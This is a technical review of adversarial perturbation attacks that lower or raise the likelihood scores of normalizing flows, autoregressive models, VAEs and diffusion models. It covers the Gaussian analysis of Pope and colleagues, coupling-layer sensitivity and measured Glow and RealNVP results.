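# Out-of-distribution attacks on deep generative models: perturbing inputs to lower their likelihood

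## Likelihood scores and the attacks that lower them

A generative model learns the distribution of a set of data, such as photographs or handwritten digits, so that it can produce new examples of the same kind. A likelihood-based generative model can also take any input and compute its likelihood, a number that measures how probable the input is under the learned distribution. Some anomaly detectors and compression programs rely on this number, and an out-of-distribution attack sharply lowers it. The attacker takes a normal input and adds a small perturbation, often too faint to see, chosen to lower the likelihood as much as possible. Condessa and Kolter named the attack in *Provably robust deep generative models* (2020).

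Attacks on likelihood scores derive from adversarial examples for image classifiers. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reproduces the best-known case, in which a faint pattern added to a photograph of a panda leads a network to label it a gibbon with high confidence. An attack on a generative model needs no labels because it targets the likelihood score directly.

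### How each model family computes the score

Training adjusts a model's parameters to make the log-likelihood of the training examples as high as possible. Model families differ in how they can calculate this log-likelihood and in how exact the result is.

A normalizing flow calculates it exactly. The model is an invertible function f that turns a latent vector z, sampled from a simple distribution (usually a standard normal), into a data point x = f(z). To score an input, the program runs f backwards to find z, looks up the density of z, and corrects for how much f stretches or compresses space around that point. Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*, give this change-of-variables formula as

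log p(x) = log p(z) − log |det ∂f(z)/∂z|

The determinant measures the local change in volume. If f doubles a number, it spreads the same probability over twice the length, so the density at x is half the density at z and the formula subtracts log 2. Practical flows chain many invertible layers whose determinants are quick to compute. RealNVP's layers are in effect invertible rescalings, and Glow adds invertible 1×1 convolutions, which generalise the shuffling of an image's channels.

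Autoregressive models are exact too. Such a model puts the values of an image, or the tokens of a text (words and fragments of words), in a fixed order and predicts each from the ones before it. The chain rule of probability combines the predictions into a score for the whole input:

log p(x) = Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

PixelCNN predicts each value in an image from the values before it, as most language models do with the tokens in a text. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, three per pixel, so its log-likelihood is a sum of 3,072 terms. Changing one pixel alters that pixel's own terms and those of later pixels that the network predicts from it.

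For a variational autoencoder (VAE) the exact calculation is out of reach. The decoder of a VAE turns a short latent code z into a distribution over inputs, p(x | z), and the likelihood of x is the average of p(x | z) over every possible code. No one can evaluate that integral for a deep network. The VAE therefore has a second network, the encoder, which takes x and outputs a distribution q(z | x) over the codes that could plausibly have produced it. With its help the program computes the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which never exceeds the log-likelihood:

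log p(x) ≥ E_q[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards good reconstruction. In the VAE that Condessa and Kolter use, the decoder outputs a normal distribution with a fixed variance σ₀², so this term equals, up to a constant, the negative squared pixel error divided by 2σ₀². The second term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's output distribution for this input is from the prior p(z), a standard normal. If the encoder outputs means μⱼ and variances σⱼ², the divergence is ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − log σⱼ² − 1), which is zero only when every mean is 0 and every variance is 1. An attacker can lower the ELBO by worsening the reconstruction, moving the encoder's output away from the prior, or both. The bound is tight only if q matches the true distribution of codes given x, so a fall in the ELBO may overstate the fall in the likelihood. Choi, Jang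 and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, used the tighter importance-weighted bound, which combines several sampled codes per image (16 in their experiments).

Diffusion models, the basis of many image generators, also rely on a bound, the ELBO. They learn to reverse a process that adds noise to an image in many small steps until only noise remains. Their ELBO sums one term for nearly every step, and each term measures how closely the network's denoising matches the true reversal of that step. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) notes that estimating the likelihood under a VAE or a diffusion model in practice means computing the ELBO. The computation uses random draws, of codes in VAEs and of noise in diffusion models, so two evaluations of the same image differ slightly. An attacker who wants a steady gradient therefore has to average over several draws.

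Generative adversarial networks (GANs) fall outside all this. They produce images but give no likelihood for them, so the attack has nothing to lower.

### Negative log-likelihood and bits per dimension

The probability of any particular image is a minute number. Researchers therefore report the negative log-likelihood (NLL), −log p(x), where a higher value means a less probable input. Lowering the likelihood and raising the NLL are the same thing. For images the usual unit is bits per dimension, which is the NLL with logarithms in base 2, divided by the number D of input values:

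bits per dimension = −log₂ p(x) / D

An ordinary image file stores each value as one of 256 levels. A model that gave all 256 levels the same probability would score 8 bits per dimension on every image, since log₂ 256 = 8. A trained model should score much lower on images like those it learned from. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018), for example, reports 3.02 bits per dimension for a pretrained PixelCNN on the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs. That is about 9,300 bits for a whole image, against 24,576 for the uniform model. A score above 8 means that the trained model gives an image less probability than the uniform model does.

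Small differences in bits per dimension correspond to enormous ratios in probability. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so one extra bit per dimension divides its probability by 2 to the power 3,072.

A flow's score in bits per dimension depends on the scale of the pixels, because flows return a density. The same model scores about 8 bits per dimension lower if pixel values run from 0 to 1 than if they run from 0 to 255. Published figures normally use the larger scale, which is the one the yardstick of 8 applies to. Not everyone reports bits per dimension. Condessa and Kolter report the ELBO directly, with −28.36 for an ordinary VAE on the test set of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Such figures are useful for comparing a model before and after an attack, but not for comparing a VAE with a flow from another paper.

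### Finding the perturbation

Condessa and Kolter write the attack as an optimisation problem. For an input x, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that solves

minimise log p(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring the size of δ. Condessa and Kolter use the ℓ∞ norm, and so do Pope and colleagues in their experiments on deep flows. It caps the change to each pixel value separately, so every value may move by up to ε. Under the ℓ2 norm, which is ordinary Euclidean length, the attacker has one allowance for the whole image and may spend most of it on a few pixels.

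A deep network's likelihood has no simple minimum to solve for, so attackers follow the gradient. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does so in a single step. Its inventors built it to raise a classifier's loss, the quantity that training reduces. Against a generative model the NLL takes the place of that loss, and the perturbed input is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ NLL(x))

The program first computes the gradient of the NLL with respect to the input, which measures how fast the score would rise if each pixel value rose a little. It does this with backpropagation, the procedure also used to train the network. It then uses only the gradient's signs, not its sizes, adding ε to every value with a positive gradient and subtracting ε from every value with a negative one. Finally, it clips values below 0 or above 255 to the valid range.

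Discarding the gradient sizes is the right choice under an ℓ∞ budget, which caps the change to every input value equally. For a small perturbation, the NLL changes by roughly the sum, over all values, of gradient times change. That sum is largest when every value moves by the full cap in the direction of its gradient, however weak the gradient is.

"Roughly" is where FGSM loses ground. The gradient at the original image is only a local guide, and after a full step of ε it may point elsewhere. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and checks the direction again after each one:

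1. Start at the original image x and choose a step size α smaller than ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the NLL at the current image and move every value by α in the direction of its sign.
3. Return any value that now lies more than ε from its original to the edge of the permitted range, then clip everything to between 0 and 255.
4. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.

With a budget of 8 and a step size of 2, a pixel value of 100 can rise to 108 in four steps. A fifth step would take it to 110, but the projection returns it to 108. If the gradient at that pixel later changes sign, the value can fall to as low as 92. Wiyatno and colleagues call this loop the basic iterative method. Pope and colleagues turned it into an attack on flows by replacing the classification loss with the log-likelihood.

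The procedure requires an input that can change by small amounts. In this form, the attack therefore applies to images and similar signals, where values such as pixel intensities can be adjusted slightly, but not to text, because word tokens are discrete.

If PGD finds a perturbation that ruins the likelihood score, that proves the model is weak at that input, but a failed search does not prove the model is robust there, because PGD can miss worse perturbations, as Condessa and Kolter point out. Measured drops in likelihood are therefore lower bounds on what an attacker could achieve. Experiments also need a control, because any added noise might lower the likelihood of a clean image. Pope and colleagues therefore compare their attacks with uniform random noise, and only the drop beyond what the noise causes can be attributed to the gradient.

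### What the attacker knows, and how much may change

Both methods need the gradient, and computing it exactly requires the model's architecture and weights. Wiyatno and colleagues call this the white-box setting, as opposed to the black-box setting, in which the attacker sees only the model's outputs. They consider black-box attacks more realistic, since an attacker seldom knows the target model's internals, but they defend white-box tests as a measure of the worst case. Keeping a classifier's internals secret also offers little protection, because perturbations computed on one model often fool another. The standard experiments on likelihoods are white-box, so they show how fragile a model is but don't establish how easily an outsider could exploit it.

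How much a result means depends on the size of the budget, and papers quote budgets on different scales. In one demonstration by Pope and colleagues, an attack with ε = 8 raised the NLL that Glow gave a picture of a frog from 1.6 to 150. A budget of 8 makes sense only for pixel values from 0 to 255. Condessa and Kolter use budgets such as 0.1, and their VAE's decoder ends in a sigmoid function, which implies pixel values from 0 to 1. Dividing the frog's budget by 255 gives about 0.03 on this scale. Multiplying the VAE's 0.1 by 255 gives 25.5 levels, a little over three times the frog's budget. The largest attack that Condessa and Kolter plot, at 0.2, allows each pixel to move by 51 levels, while their smallest training budget, 0.01, allows only about two and a half.

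Whether a perturbation within a given budget is visible also depends on the image. A shift of eight levels disappears in the texture of a photograph, while a shift of 25 can leave a grey haze on the black background of a handwritten digit. The norm limits only the size of the change, so someone still has to look at the image to check that the change is unnoticeable.

### The reverse attack and a clash of names

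An attacker can also use the same method to start from an abnormal input and follow the gradient towards higher likelihood, producing an input that is still abnormal but has the score of a normal one. Pope and colleagues did this with an image of random noise. Glow, trained on CIFAR-10, gave the noise an NLL of 11, well above the uniform model's 8. After the attack the NLL was 4.2, although the image still looked like noise.

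Condessa and Kolter name attacks by where the perturbation moves the input. They call raising an abnormal input's likelihood an into-distribution attack and lowering a normal input's likelihood an out-of-distribution attack. Pope and colleagues had named attacks by where the input starts, so their "in-distribution attack" lowers the likelihood of normal images and their "out-of-distribution attack" raises the likelihood of abnormal ones. Comparing the two papers' results therefore requires swapping the labels. The rest of this report uses Condessa and Kolter's terms.

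Into-distribution attacks were used before either paper named them. Choi and colleagues used FGSM to raise the likelihood of meaningless inputs under a VAE, then tried to detect those inputs by their scores. They measured success by AUROC, which is 100 for perfect separation and 50 for guessing. The AUROC was 0 for a VAE trained on MNIST and 0.1 for one trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing thumbnails. A value of 0 means every attacked input scored as more normal than every genuine test image. The KL term on its own still separated the two groups perfectly, as did a score that combined five separately trained models. These two results are weak evidence of robustness, because the attack targeted only the likelihood of a single model.

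*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* considers attackers who take the detector into account. An earlier defence had used a PixelCNN to flag adversarial examples aimed at a classifier, on the theory that such images have low likelihood. This was true when the attacker did not know about the PixelCNN. An attacker with access to it could optimise against both models at once and produce images that the classifier got wrong and that had a higher likelihood than the originals.

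Condessa and Kolter set aside the into-distribution attack because it is harder to defend against than the out-of-distribution attack. Developers have plenty of normal examples, which are all they need to train a model against out-of-distribution attacks. To train against into-distribution attacks, they would need a sample of everything that is not normal, and it is hard even to say what that sample should contain.

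### From reconstructions to likelihoods

The first attacks on VAEs aimed to control the decoder's output rather than to lower the input's likelihood. Kos, Fischer and Song (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, imagined two people who save bandwidth by sending each other latent codes instead of pictures. An attacker with a copy of their shared VAE gives the sender a slightly altered picture of a kitten, and the receiver's decoder turns its code into an image the attacker chose, such as a request for money. Kos and colleagues tried three ways of finding the alteration. The first attached a classifier to the encoder and attacked the classifier, the second used the VAE's training loss with a target picture substituted in the reconstruction term, and the third moved the latent code directly towards that of the target. On photographs of street numbers, the third method made about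 85 of 100 attacked images come out as convincing zeros, compared with about 5 for the second. Tabacof and colleagues published a similar attack on latent codes at about the same time.

A failed variant by Kos and colleagues came close to an out-of-distribution attack. It dropped the target and tried to push the latent code as far from its original position as possible. That distance has no upper bound, and the search usually ended in an unusable image. Their formulation only penalised large perturbations, whereas the later attacks on likelihood set a hard limit on perturbation size.

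Choi and colleagues connected these attacks to likelihood in 2018. In their experiments they perturbed inputs towards higher likelihood, but they remarked in one sentence that a gradient step in the reverse direction turns a normal image into one that looks identical and has low likelihood. They credited this observation to Kos and colleagues, who had judged their attacks by what the decoder produced.

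In November 2019, Pope and colleagues released a study of flows devoted to the subject of this remark, which AISTATS published the following year. They knew of no earlier work on the robustness of likelihood-based models to such perturbations. In April 2020, Condessa and Kolter defined both attacks and introduced a VAE trained to maximise a guaranteed lower bound on the ELBO.

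## Why a small change can cost so much likelihood

Data can vary a great deal in one direction and hardly at all in another. A shift too small to see can therefore move an input far outside the range of the training data if the data hardly vary in that direction. Pope and colleagues worked this out exactly for the simplest flow, in which f only stretches, rotates and shifts the latent vector. When the latent vector is standard normal, the output has a multivariate Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix K, which describes how much each input value varies and how the values vary together.

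### The optimal attack on a Gaussian model

The log-likelihood of an input x under this model is

log p(x) = C − ½ (x − μ)ᵀ K⁻¹ (x − μ)

where C does not depend on x. If the perturbation δ may have a Euclidean length of at most ε, the attacker has to

maximise ½ (x − μ + δ)ᵀ K⁻¹ (x − μ + δ) subject to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε

This becomes much easier with axes along the eigenvectors of K, which are perpendicular directions in which the data vary independently. Let λᵢ be the variance of the data along axis i, aᵢ the input's displacement from the mean along that axis, and dᵢ the perturbation's component. Rotating the axes leaves all lengths unchanged, so the task is now to

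maximise ½ Σᵢ (aᵢ + dᵢ)² / λᵢ subject to Σᵢ dᵢ² ≤ ε²

Dividing by λᵢ means that distance counts in standard deviations, so a short step along a narrow axis can cost as much as a very long one along a wide axis. The best attack spends the whole budget, because a longer step away from the mean always costs more. At the optimum the attacker can gain nothing by shifting budget from one axis to another. Lagrange's method turns this condition into one equation per axis, (aᵢ + dᵢ)/λᵢ = νdᵢ, in which all axes share the multiplier ν. Solving for dᵢ gives

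dᵢ = aᵢ / (νλᵢ − 1)

The squares of the components must add up to ε², and several values of ν may satisfy this. The one that gives the maximum has νλᵢ at least 1 on every axis. Every component then points away from the mean, and its size relative to aᵢ is largest where the variance is smallest.

This is Theorem 3.1 of Pope and colleagues, who write 2η for ν and state the budget condition as Σᵢ cᵢ²/(1 − 2ηλᵢ)² = ε². The printed theorem defines c as UᵀK, where U holds the eigenvectors of K, but this is a misprint because UᵀK is a matrix and c has to be a vector. The proof uses the correct definition, c = Uᵀ(μ − x).

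The optimal perturbation is simple in two special cases. If the covariance is spherical, with the same variance σ² in every direction, the formula multiplies every aᵢ by the same factor. The perturbation then points straight away from the mean and lowers the log-likelihood by (2ε‖x − μ‖ + ε²)/2σ². If the input is exactly at the mean, every aᵢ is zero. The optimal perturbation then has length ε, points either way along the axis with the smallest variance, and lowers the log-likelihood by ε²/2λ_min.

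Suppose two input values have variances of 1 and 0.0001, so their standard deviations are 1 and 0.01, and the input lies one standard deviation from the mean on each axis. The attack can move the input by a distance of 0.1. Moving it that far from the mean along the wide axis takes it from 1 to 1.1 standard deviations and lowers the log-likelihood by ½(1.1² − 1²), or about 0.1 nats (a nat is the unit of log-likelihood with natural logarithms). The same change along the narrow axis takes it from 1 to 11 standard deviations and lowers the log-likelihood by ½(11² − 1²) = 60 nats, which divides the density by about 10²⁶. The optimal attack is almost entirely along the narrow axis and moves the input by less than 0.0001 along the wide one. The gradient at the original input accounts for only 10 of the 60 nats, and the curvature accounts for the other 50.

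The flow has to stretch the narrow axis a hundredfold to turn the data into a standard normal distribution, so a change of 0.1 in the input along that axis becomes a change of 10 in the latent code. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) points out that the volume term in a flow's training objective rewards such stretching and so encourages sensitivity to small changes in the input. Designers of classifiers and autoencoders have long added penalties to reduce such sensitivity.

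### Why random noise does less harm

A random perturbation of length ε is equally likely to point in any direction, so its squared component along each of the n axes averages ε²/n. The terms proportional to aᵢ average to zero, so the expected drop in log-likelihood is (ε²/2n) Σᵢ 1/λᵢ.

Suppose one of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 directions has variance 0.0001 and the rest have variance 1. If the input is at the mean, an attack of length 0.1 along the narrow direction lowers the log-likelihood by 50 nats, while random noise of the same length lowers it by about 0.02. With 30 narrow directions, the noise lowers it by about half a nat, still a hundredth of the attack's effect.

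If all 3,072 directions were narrow, noise would also lower the log-likelihood by 50 nats, as much as the attack does for an input at the mean. However, typical inputs in a high-dimensional spherical Gaussian lie about σ√n from the mean, and an attack that pushes them outwards on every axis would lower the log-likelihood by about 600 nats. Noise pushes outwards on some axes and inwards on others, so it would not produce this larger drop.

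### One perturbation for all inputs

Pope and colleagues also looked for a universal perturbation, a single vector δ that lowers the average likelihood of all inputs as far as possible. When they expand the average, the term that combines δ with x − μ vanishes because x − μ averages to zero. This leaves the attacker only ½ δᵀK⁻¹δ to maximise. The problem is the same as for an input at the mean, so the best attack again puts the whole budget on the narrowest axis.

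In the two-value example, the universal perturbation lowers the log-likelihood by 50 nats on average. Fitting the perturbation to each input, which mostly means choosing the better sign, raises the average reduction to about 58 nats. An attacker can therefore get most of this reduction by computing one vector in advance and adding it to every input. A Gaussian model takes its covariance from the training data, so the attacker could estimate the vector from a sample of similar data, without access to the model.

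The derivation covers only the Gaussian case. For deep flows, Pope and colleagues used PGD to compute a separate perturbation for each image, so their experiments don't show how well a universal perturbation would work.

### Narrow directions in images

Photographs have many narrow directions because neighbouring pixels tend to be nearly equal. If two neighbours have the same variance and a correlation of 0.98, the variance in the direction where both rise together is 99 times the variance in the direction where one rises and the other falls. Raising one pixel by two levels and lowering its neighbour by two is hardly visible, but it moves the image along the narrow direction. Thousands of such changes make up a fine, noise-like pattern.

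With so many narrow directions, even random noise should noticeably lower an image's likelihood. Glow trained on CIFAR-10 gives photographs of street numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10's own images. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, added Gaussian noise to the street-number images and found that a standard deviation of about 0.01, or two and a half levels out of 255, was enough to reverse this ranking almost completely.

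*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* connects the original order of the likelihoods to the variance of the data. It approximates a model's log-likelihood near the data mean by a quadratic function, which is the form of a Gaussian's log-likelihood. If two sets of images share a mean, the difference between their average log-likelihoods then depends on their variances and on the curvature of the model. For a version of Glow whose volume term is the same for every input, the formula predicts a higher likelihood for the set with less variance, whatever the model's weights. The standard Glow gave images of a single constant colour, the extreme case of low variance, 0.589 bits per dimension, against 3.46 for the CIFAR-10 test images.

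Later experiments varied image complexity directly, usually measuring it by compressed file size. Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, simplified CIFAR-10 images by averaging blocks of pixels and complicated them by adding noise. In all five flow architectures they tried, simpler images had latent codes of higher density. In the three architectures whose volume term can vary with the input, that term was also higher for simpler images, so both parts of the likelihood increased.

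Diffusion models behave similarly. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, blurred photographs of faces and found that blur always raised the likelihood, and stronger blur raised it further. Across 1,344 images, likelihood had a 97% correlation with compressed file size, with smaller files scoring higher. Six in seven of those images were deliberately blurred, which widens the range of file sizes and probably inflates the correlation. *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that keeping the 10,000 most likely of 12,000 generated images gave no better image quality than keeping 10,000 at random. The most likely images were simple, with clean backgrounds.

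Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) made the broadest comparison in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, ranking the CIFAR-10 test images by likelihood under several models and by JPEG file size. The rank correlation, where 1 means identical orders, was 0.90 for PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN, 0.76 for a diffusion model and 0.73 for iGPT, an autoregressive transformer. They then trained Glow on only the image to which the original model had given the lowest likelihood. Its ranking of the test images still had a correlation of 0.84 to 0.89 with the fully trained model's ranking, so an abundance of simple training images cannot be the whole explanation.

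None of these complexity experiments used attacked images, but they suggest why attacks succeed so easily. A fine pattern makes an image harder to compress, and these models give such images low likelihoods.

### Where the Gaussian account stops applying

A Gaussian model has the same narrow directions around every image, but for real photographs these directions vary from image to image. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, estimated the log-likelihood of 50,000 test photographs with a network built on diffusion methods. They also measured the number of directions around individual images in which the probability stays spread out at a given scale. Images with small objects on blank backgrounds had high likelihoods and few such directions, while densely textured images had low likelihoods and could vary in nearly every direction.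 The same perturbation should therefore lower the likelihood of a plain image more than that of a textured one, a difference that a single covariance matrix can't represent.

The likelihoods of the photographs that Guth and colleagues scored also spanned a probability ratio of about 10 to the power 14,000. They would vary far less under a high-dimensional Gaussian, where nearly all samples have about the same log-likelihood per dimension because it averages many independent terms.

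The damage also grows faster with the budget than a Gaussian model predicts. Under a Gaussian, the damage is the sum of a term proportional to ε and a term proportional to ε², so doubling the budget multiplies the damage of the best attack by at least two and at most four. Pope and colleagues measured an average NLL of 3.4 bits per dimension for Glow on clean CIFAR-10 images. Under attack it was 14 at ε = 2, 320 at ε = 4 and two million at ε = 8, so the last doubling multiplied the damage by more than 6,000. A plausible reason is that each layer of a deep flow stretches a change that earlier layers have already stretched, and the amount of stretching depends on the input.

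Glow trained on photographs of bedrooms departed from the rule in the other direction. Its NLL rose only from 35.8 to 36.4 when the budget doubled from 16 to 32. Some of this flattening may be a failure of the search.

Image complexity cannot explain the largest scores either. A sensible compressor never uses much more than 8 bits per value, even for pure noise, and a score of 320 bits per dimension is far above that.

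### Is the drop an error?

The Gaussian derivation by Pope and colleagues holds even when the model is correct. If the data follow a Gaussian with variances of 1 and 0.0001, and the model has learned exactly that, the attack still lowers the log-likelihood by 60 nats. The perturbed input really is 10²⁶ times less probable, so a smaller drop would be wrong. Retraining on attacked data makes such a model more robust only by overstating the variance. Pope and colleagues nevertheless consider it a contradiction that an image which looks normal should receive a low likelihood, and they conclude that the scores of standard flows are unreliable. Choi and colleagues attribute models' failures under attack to idiosyncratic computation inside the network.

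The same may be true of photographs. *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2018) describes natural images as a low-dimensional surface in the space of all possible images. A perturbation will probably move an image off this surface, and a model that can detect the move can be used to detect the attack. A person's failure to see a difference is weak evidence that the image is still on the surface, because people are poor at seeing faint, fine patterns, even ones that a camera would rarely produce.

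The measurements by Guth and colleagues favour this objection. Around some images, the probability was confined to a limited set of directions even at scales smaller than the gap between adjacent pixel levels. A one-level change could then move the image out of the probable region. Guth and colleagues caution that the rounding of pixel values limits how reliable estimates at such small scales can be.

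The opposing view, that inputs people cannot tell apart should score alike, makes most sense when we consider what the score is for. Someone who screens medical scans for anomalies wants to know whether a scan shows something unusual, and an invisible pattern has no bearing on that. For this purpose, even a perfectly accurate density can be the wrong measure. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) compares the loss of generative models with human judgements. The loss agreed with people when the distortion was added noise, but it failed as a general measure of image quality. In rendered scenes, deleting a shadow made the picture physically wrong but also simpler, and the simplification worked against any increase in loss from the mistake. Swapping shadows between objects left the low-level statistics unchanged, and the more capable models then gave the impossible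 scenes a higher loss. This suggests that these models are somewhat sensitive to content, but that differences in complexity can hide it.

Checking whether a drop in likelihood is accurate requires an independent estimate of the true density, which nobody has for photographs. With synthetic data, the experimenter knows the density and could compare the true drop with the model's drop for the same perturbation. Guth and colleagues trained a network by a standard method on a mixture of two Gaussians in 1,000 dimensions, and it learned the correct slope of the log-density only where there were data. This suggests that the two drops are likely to differ in regions without data, which is where an attack pushes inputs.

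Agreement between separately trained models is weaker evidence. Guth and colleagues trained two networks on different halves of a dataset and found that, with 100,000 images each, they gave nearly the same likelihood to every image. At least for ordinary photographs, then, the likelihoods don't depend on which images happened to be in the training sample, but they could still reflect a bias that all such networks share. The ranking that Lu and colleagues obtained after training on one image may well reflect such a bias.

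Comparison with the uniform model's 8 bits per dimension allows a firmer judgement on the most extreme scores. Suppose a developer mixes Glow with the uniform model, giving the uniform model a weight of one in a million. The mixture can never score a CIFAR-10 image much above 8 bits per dimension, because the small weight adds only about 20 bits for the whole image. Over the 50,000 training images, the mixture scores less than a tenth of a bit worse than Glow in total. The training data therefore cannot show that Glow is right and the mixture wrong. Even if the true probability of an attacked image were low enough to justify 320 or two million bits per dimension, Glow could not have learned this from its data. The rise from 3.4 to about 8 is harder to judge, since it could be an accurate response to a pattern that hardly ever occurs in photographs.

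## Attacks on models with exact likelihoods: flows and autoregressive models

A flow evaluates an image's likelihood by computing its latent code, so an attack on the likelihood has to change that code. RealNVP and Glow consist largely of coupling layers, which can turn a change of one or two pixel levels into a far larger change in the code.

### How coupling layers magnify small changes

A coupling layer divides the values it receives into two groups, x₁ and x₂. It passes the first group on unchanged and uses it to compute a shift t and a log-scale s for every value in the second group:

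y₁ = x₁

y₂ = (x₂ + t(x₁)) · exp(s(x₁))

The next layer swaps the groups. Neural networks compute t and s, and these networks can be arbitrarily complex because inverting the layer doesn't require inverting them. To invert the layer, the program reads x₁ from the output, recomputes t and s, divides by exp(s) and subtracts t.

*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) explains how training uses this freedom. Each layer adds the sum of its log-scales to the log-likelihood, so larger scales raise it. But they also enlarge y₂, and the Gaussian term of the likelihood falls as latent values move away from zero. A large scale therefore increases the likelihood only where −t predicts x₂ closely. RealNVP often splits the pixels in a checkerboard pattern, so the network can predict each pixel in the second group from its neighbours in the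 first. In a RealNVP trained on clothing thumbnails, the scales were largest in the background and in big patches of one colour, where prediction is easiest.

A small change also lowers the likelihood most in these patches. Suppose the network usually predicts a pixel in a plain patch to within half a level. It can then multiply the prediction error by 2 and still get latent values of ordinary size. An attacker with a budget of 2 raises the pixel by two levels and lowers all its neighbours by two. The neighbours still look like a plain patch, so the scale stays at 2, but the prediction is now four levels too low. A latent value of zero moves to 8 standard deviations, which lowers the log-likelihood by ½ · 8² = 32 nats for a single pixel value. In a textured area where the usual error is ten levels, the scale would be about 0.1 and the same attack would lower the log-likelihood by less than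 a tenth of a nat.

A perturbation of x₁ can also change the scale. Raising s by 1 adds one nat to the log-likelihood through the volume term, but it multiplies the latent value by 2.7 and its square by 7.4. For the pixel already at 8 standard deviations, the larger square lowers the log-likelihood by another 204 nats.

Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020) proved in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks* that this multiplication has no overall limit. They use the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can increase the distance between two inputs. In an affine layer, which has both a scale and a shift, the effect of a change in x₁ grows with the size of x₂, so no single constant holds for all inputs. By enlarging the values, one layer can also make the next more sensitive. An additive layer has only the shift t, so its Lipschitz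 constant is at most one plus that of t. Its volume term is also the same for every input, and *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) classifies flows by this property.

If an additive flow has a standard normal latent code z and an overall Lipschitz constant L, a perturbation of length ε can lower the log-likelihood by at most Lε‖z‖ + ½L²ε² nats. L may be enormous for a deep network, but the bound grows only quadratically in ε. Affine flows have no such bound.

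Pope and colleagues did not measure how the drop in likelihood divides between the Gaussian term and the volume term, but the sizes of their scores leave little doubt that most of it came from the Gaussian term. To raise the score on CIFAR-10 from 3.4 to 320 bits per dimension through the Gaussian term alone, the attack would have to push a typical latent value to about 21 standard deviations from the mean. To do it through the volume term alone, the flow would have to compress the space around the image by a factor of about 10⁹⁵ in each of 3,072 directions. It is less certain how much of the Gaussian term's growth came from affine scaling, because Pope and colleagues trained Glow with the default settings of its code and don't report whether its coupling layers were affine or additive.

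### Measured drops for Glow and RealNVP

Pope and colleagues attacked two versions of Glow, both trained in the normal way. They used 32 PGD steps on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and 40 steps on 1,200 images from LSUN Bedrooms, a collection of bedroom photographs. The average scores, in bits per dimension, were:

| Budget (levels out of 255) | Glow on CIFAR-10 | Glow on LSUN Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|
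| 0 (clean) | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 14 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 320 | 15.2 |
| 8 | 2.0 million | 27.0 |
| 16 | not reported | 35.8 |
| 32 | not reported | 36.4 |

An invisible change of at most one level per value raised the CIFAR-10 score by 2.9 bits per dimension. Over 3,072 values that is about 8,900 bits, so the average attack divided the image's probability by about 2^8,900. At two levels, both averages were worse than the uniform model's score of 8 bits per dimension. The attacked CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 14, which made them less probable than the picture of pure noise that had scored 11 under Glow.

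Scores below 8 are harder to judge against the uniform model, but Glow can be held to a stricter standard, a mixture of Glow and a second model that takes an image from Glow and shifts every value at random by −1, 0 or 1. The second model gives any shifted image at least 1/3³⁰⁷² of the probability Glow gives the original, so the shift adds at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits per dimension. If the second model has a weight of one in a million, the mixture scores practically the same as Glow on the training images. Yet its average under any attack with a budget of 1 could not exceed about 5.0, provided the attacked image still has whole-number levels. Glow's average was 6.3. With shifts of up to eight levels, the limit is about 7.5, compared with two million for Glow. Fitting the training images as well as Glow does therefore doesn't require the score to rise as much as it did, even under the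 weakest attack.

RealNVP was fragile too. Pope and colleagues attacked it with a budget of 8 and varied the number of steps:

| RealNVP trained on | Clean | Noise, no attack | 10 PGD steps | 20 PGD steps | 50 PGD steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 2.9 | 5.8 | 14.3 | 17.9 | 24.9 |
| LSUN Bedrooms | 2.7 | 4.8 | 10.9 | 14.4 | 19.8 |

CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces. On both datasets, noise with the same budget raised the score only about an eighth as much as 50 steps did. Part of the noise's effect is unavoidable because noise spread evenly over 16 levels contains log₂ 16 = 4 bits of unpredictable information per value. Apart from values clipped at black or white, even a perfect model would have to score the noisy images at 4 or more on average.

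The attack was still lowering the likelihood after 50 steps. A value that has moved by the full eight levels can still switch between +8 and −8, and with thousands of values there is a vast number of combinations of signs. In a deep flow, the best sign for one value depends on the others, because they help determine the shifts and scales that the layers apply to it. The search therefore takes many steps, and a longer attack with the same budget can push RealNVP's likelihood below the 50-step figures. Glow and RealNVP also cannot be ranked by robustness from these results, because the attacks used different numbers of steps and different datasets.

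### An average of two million and a frog at 150

The frog picture that Pope and colleagues use as their example scored 150 at a budget of 8, while the average over the CIFAR-10 test set was two million. A few extreme scores probably dominate this average, because the Gaussian term squares the latent values and the layers can magnify those values by very different amounts for different images. If 9,999 images scored 150 and one scored 20 billion, the average would be about two million. The median would describe the typical image better, but Pope and colleagues report only the mean.

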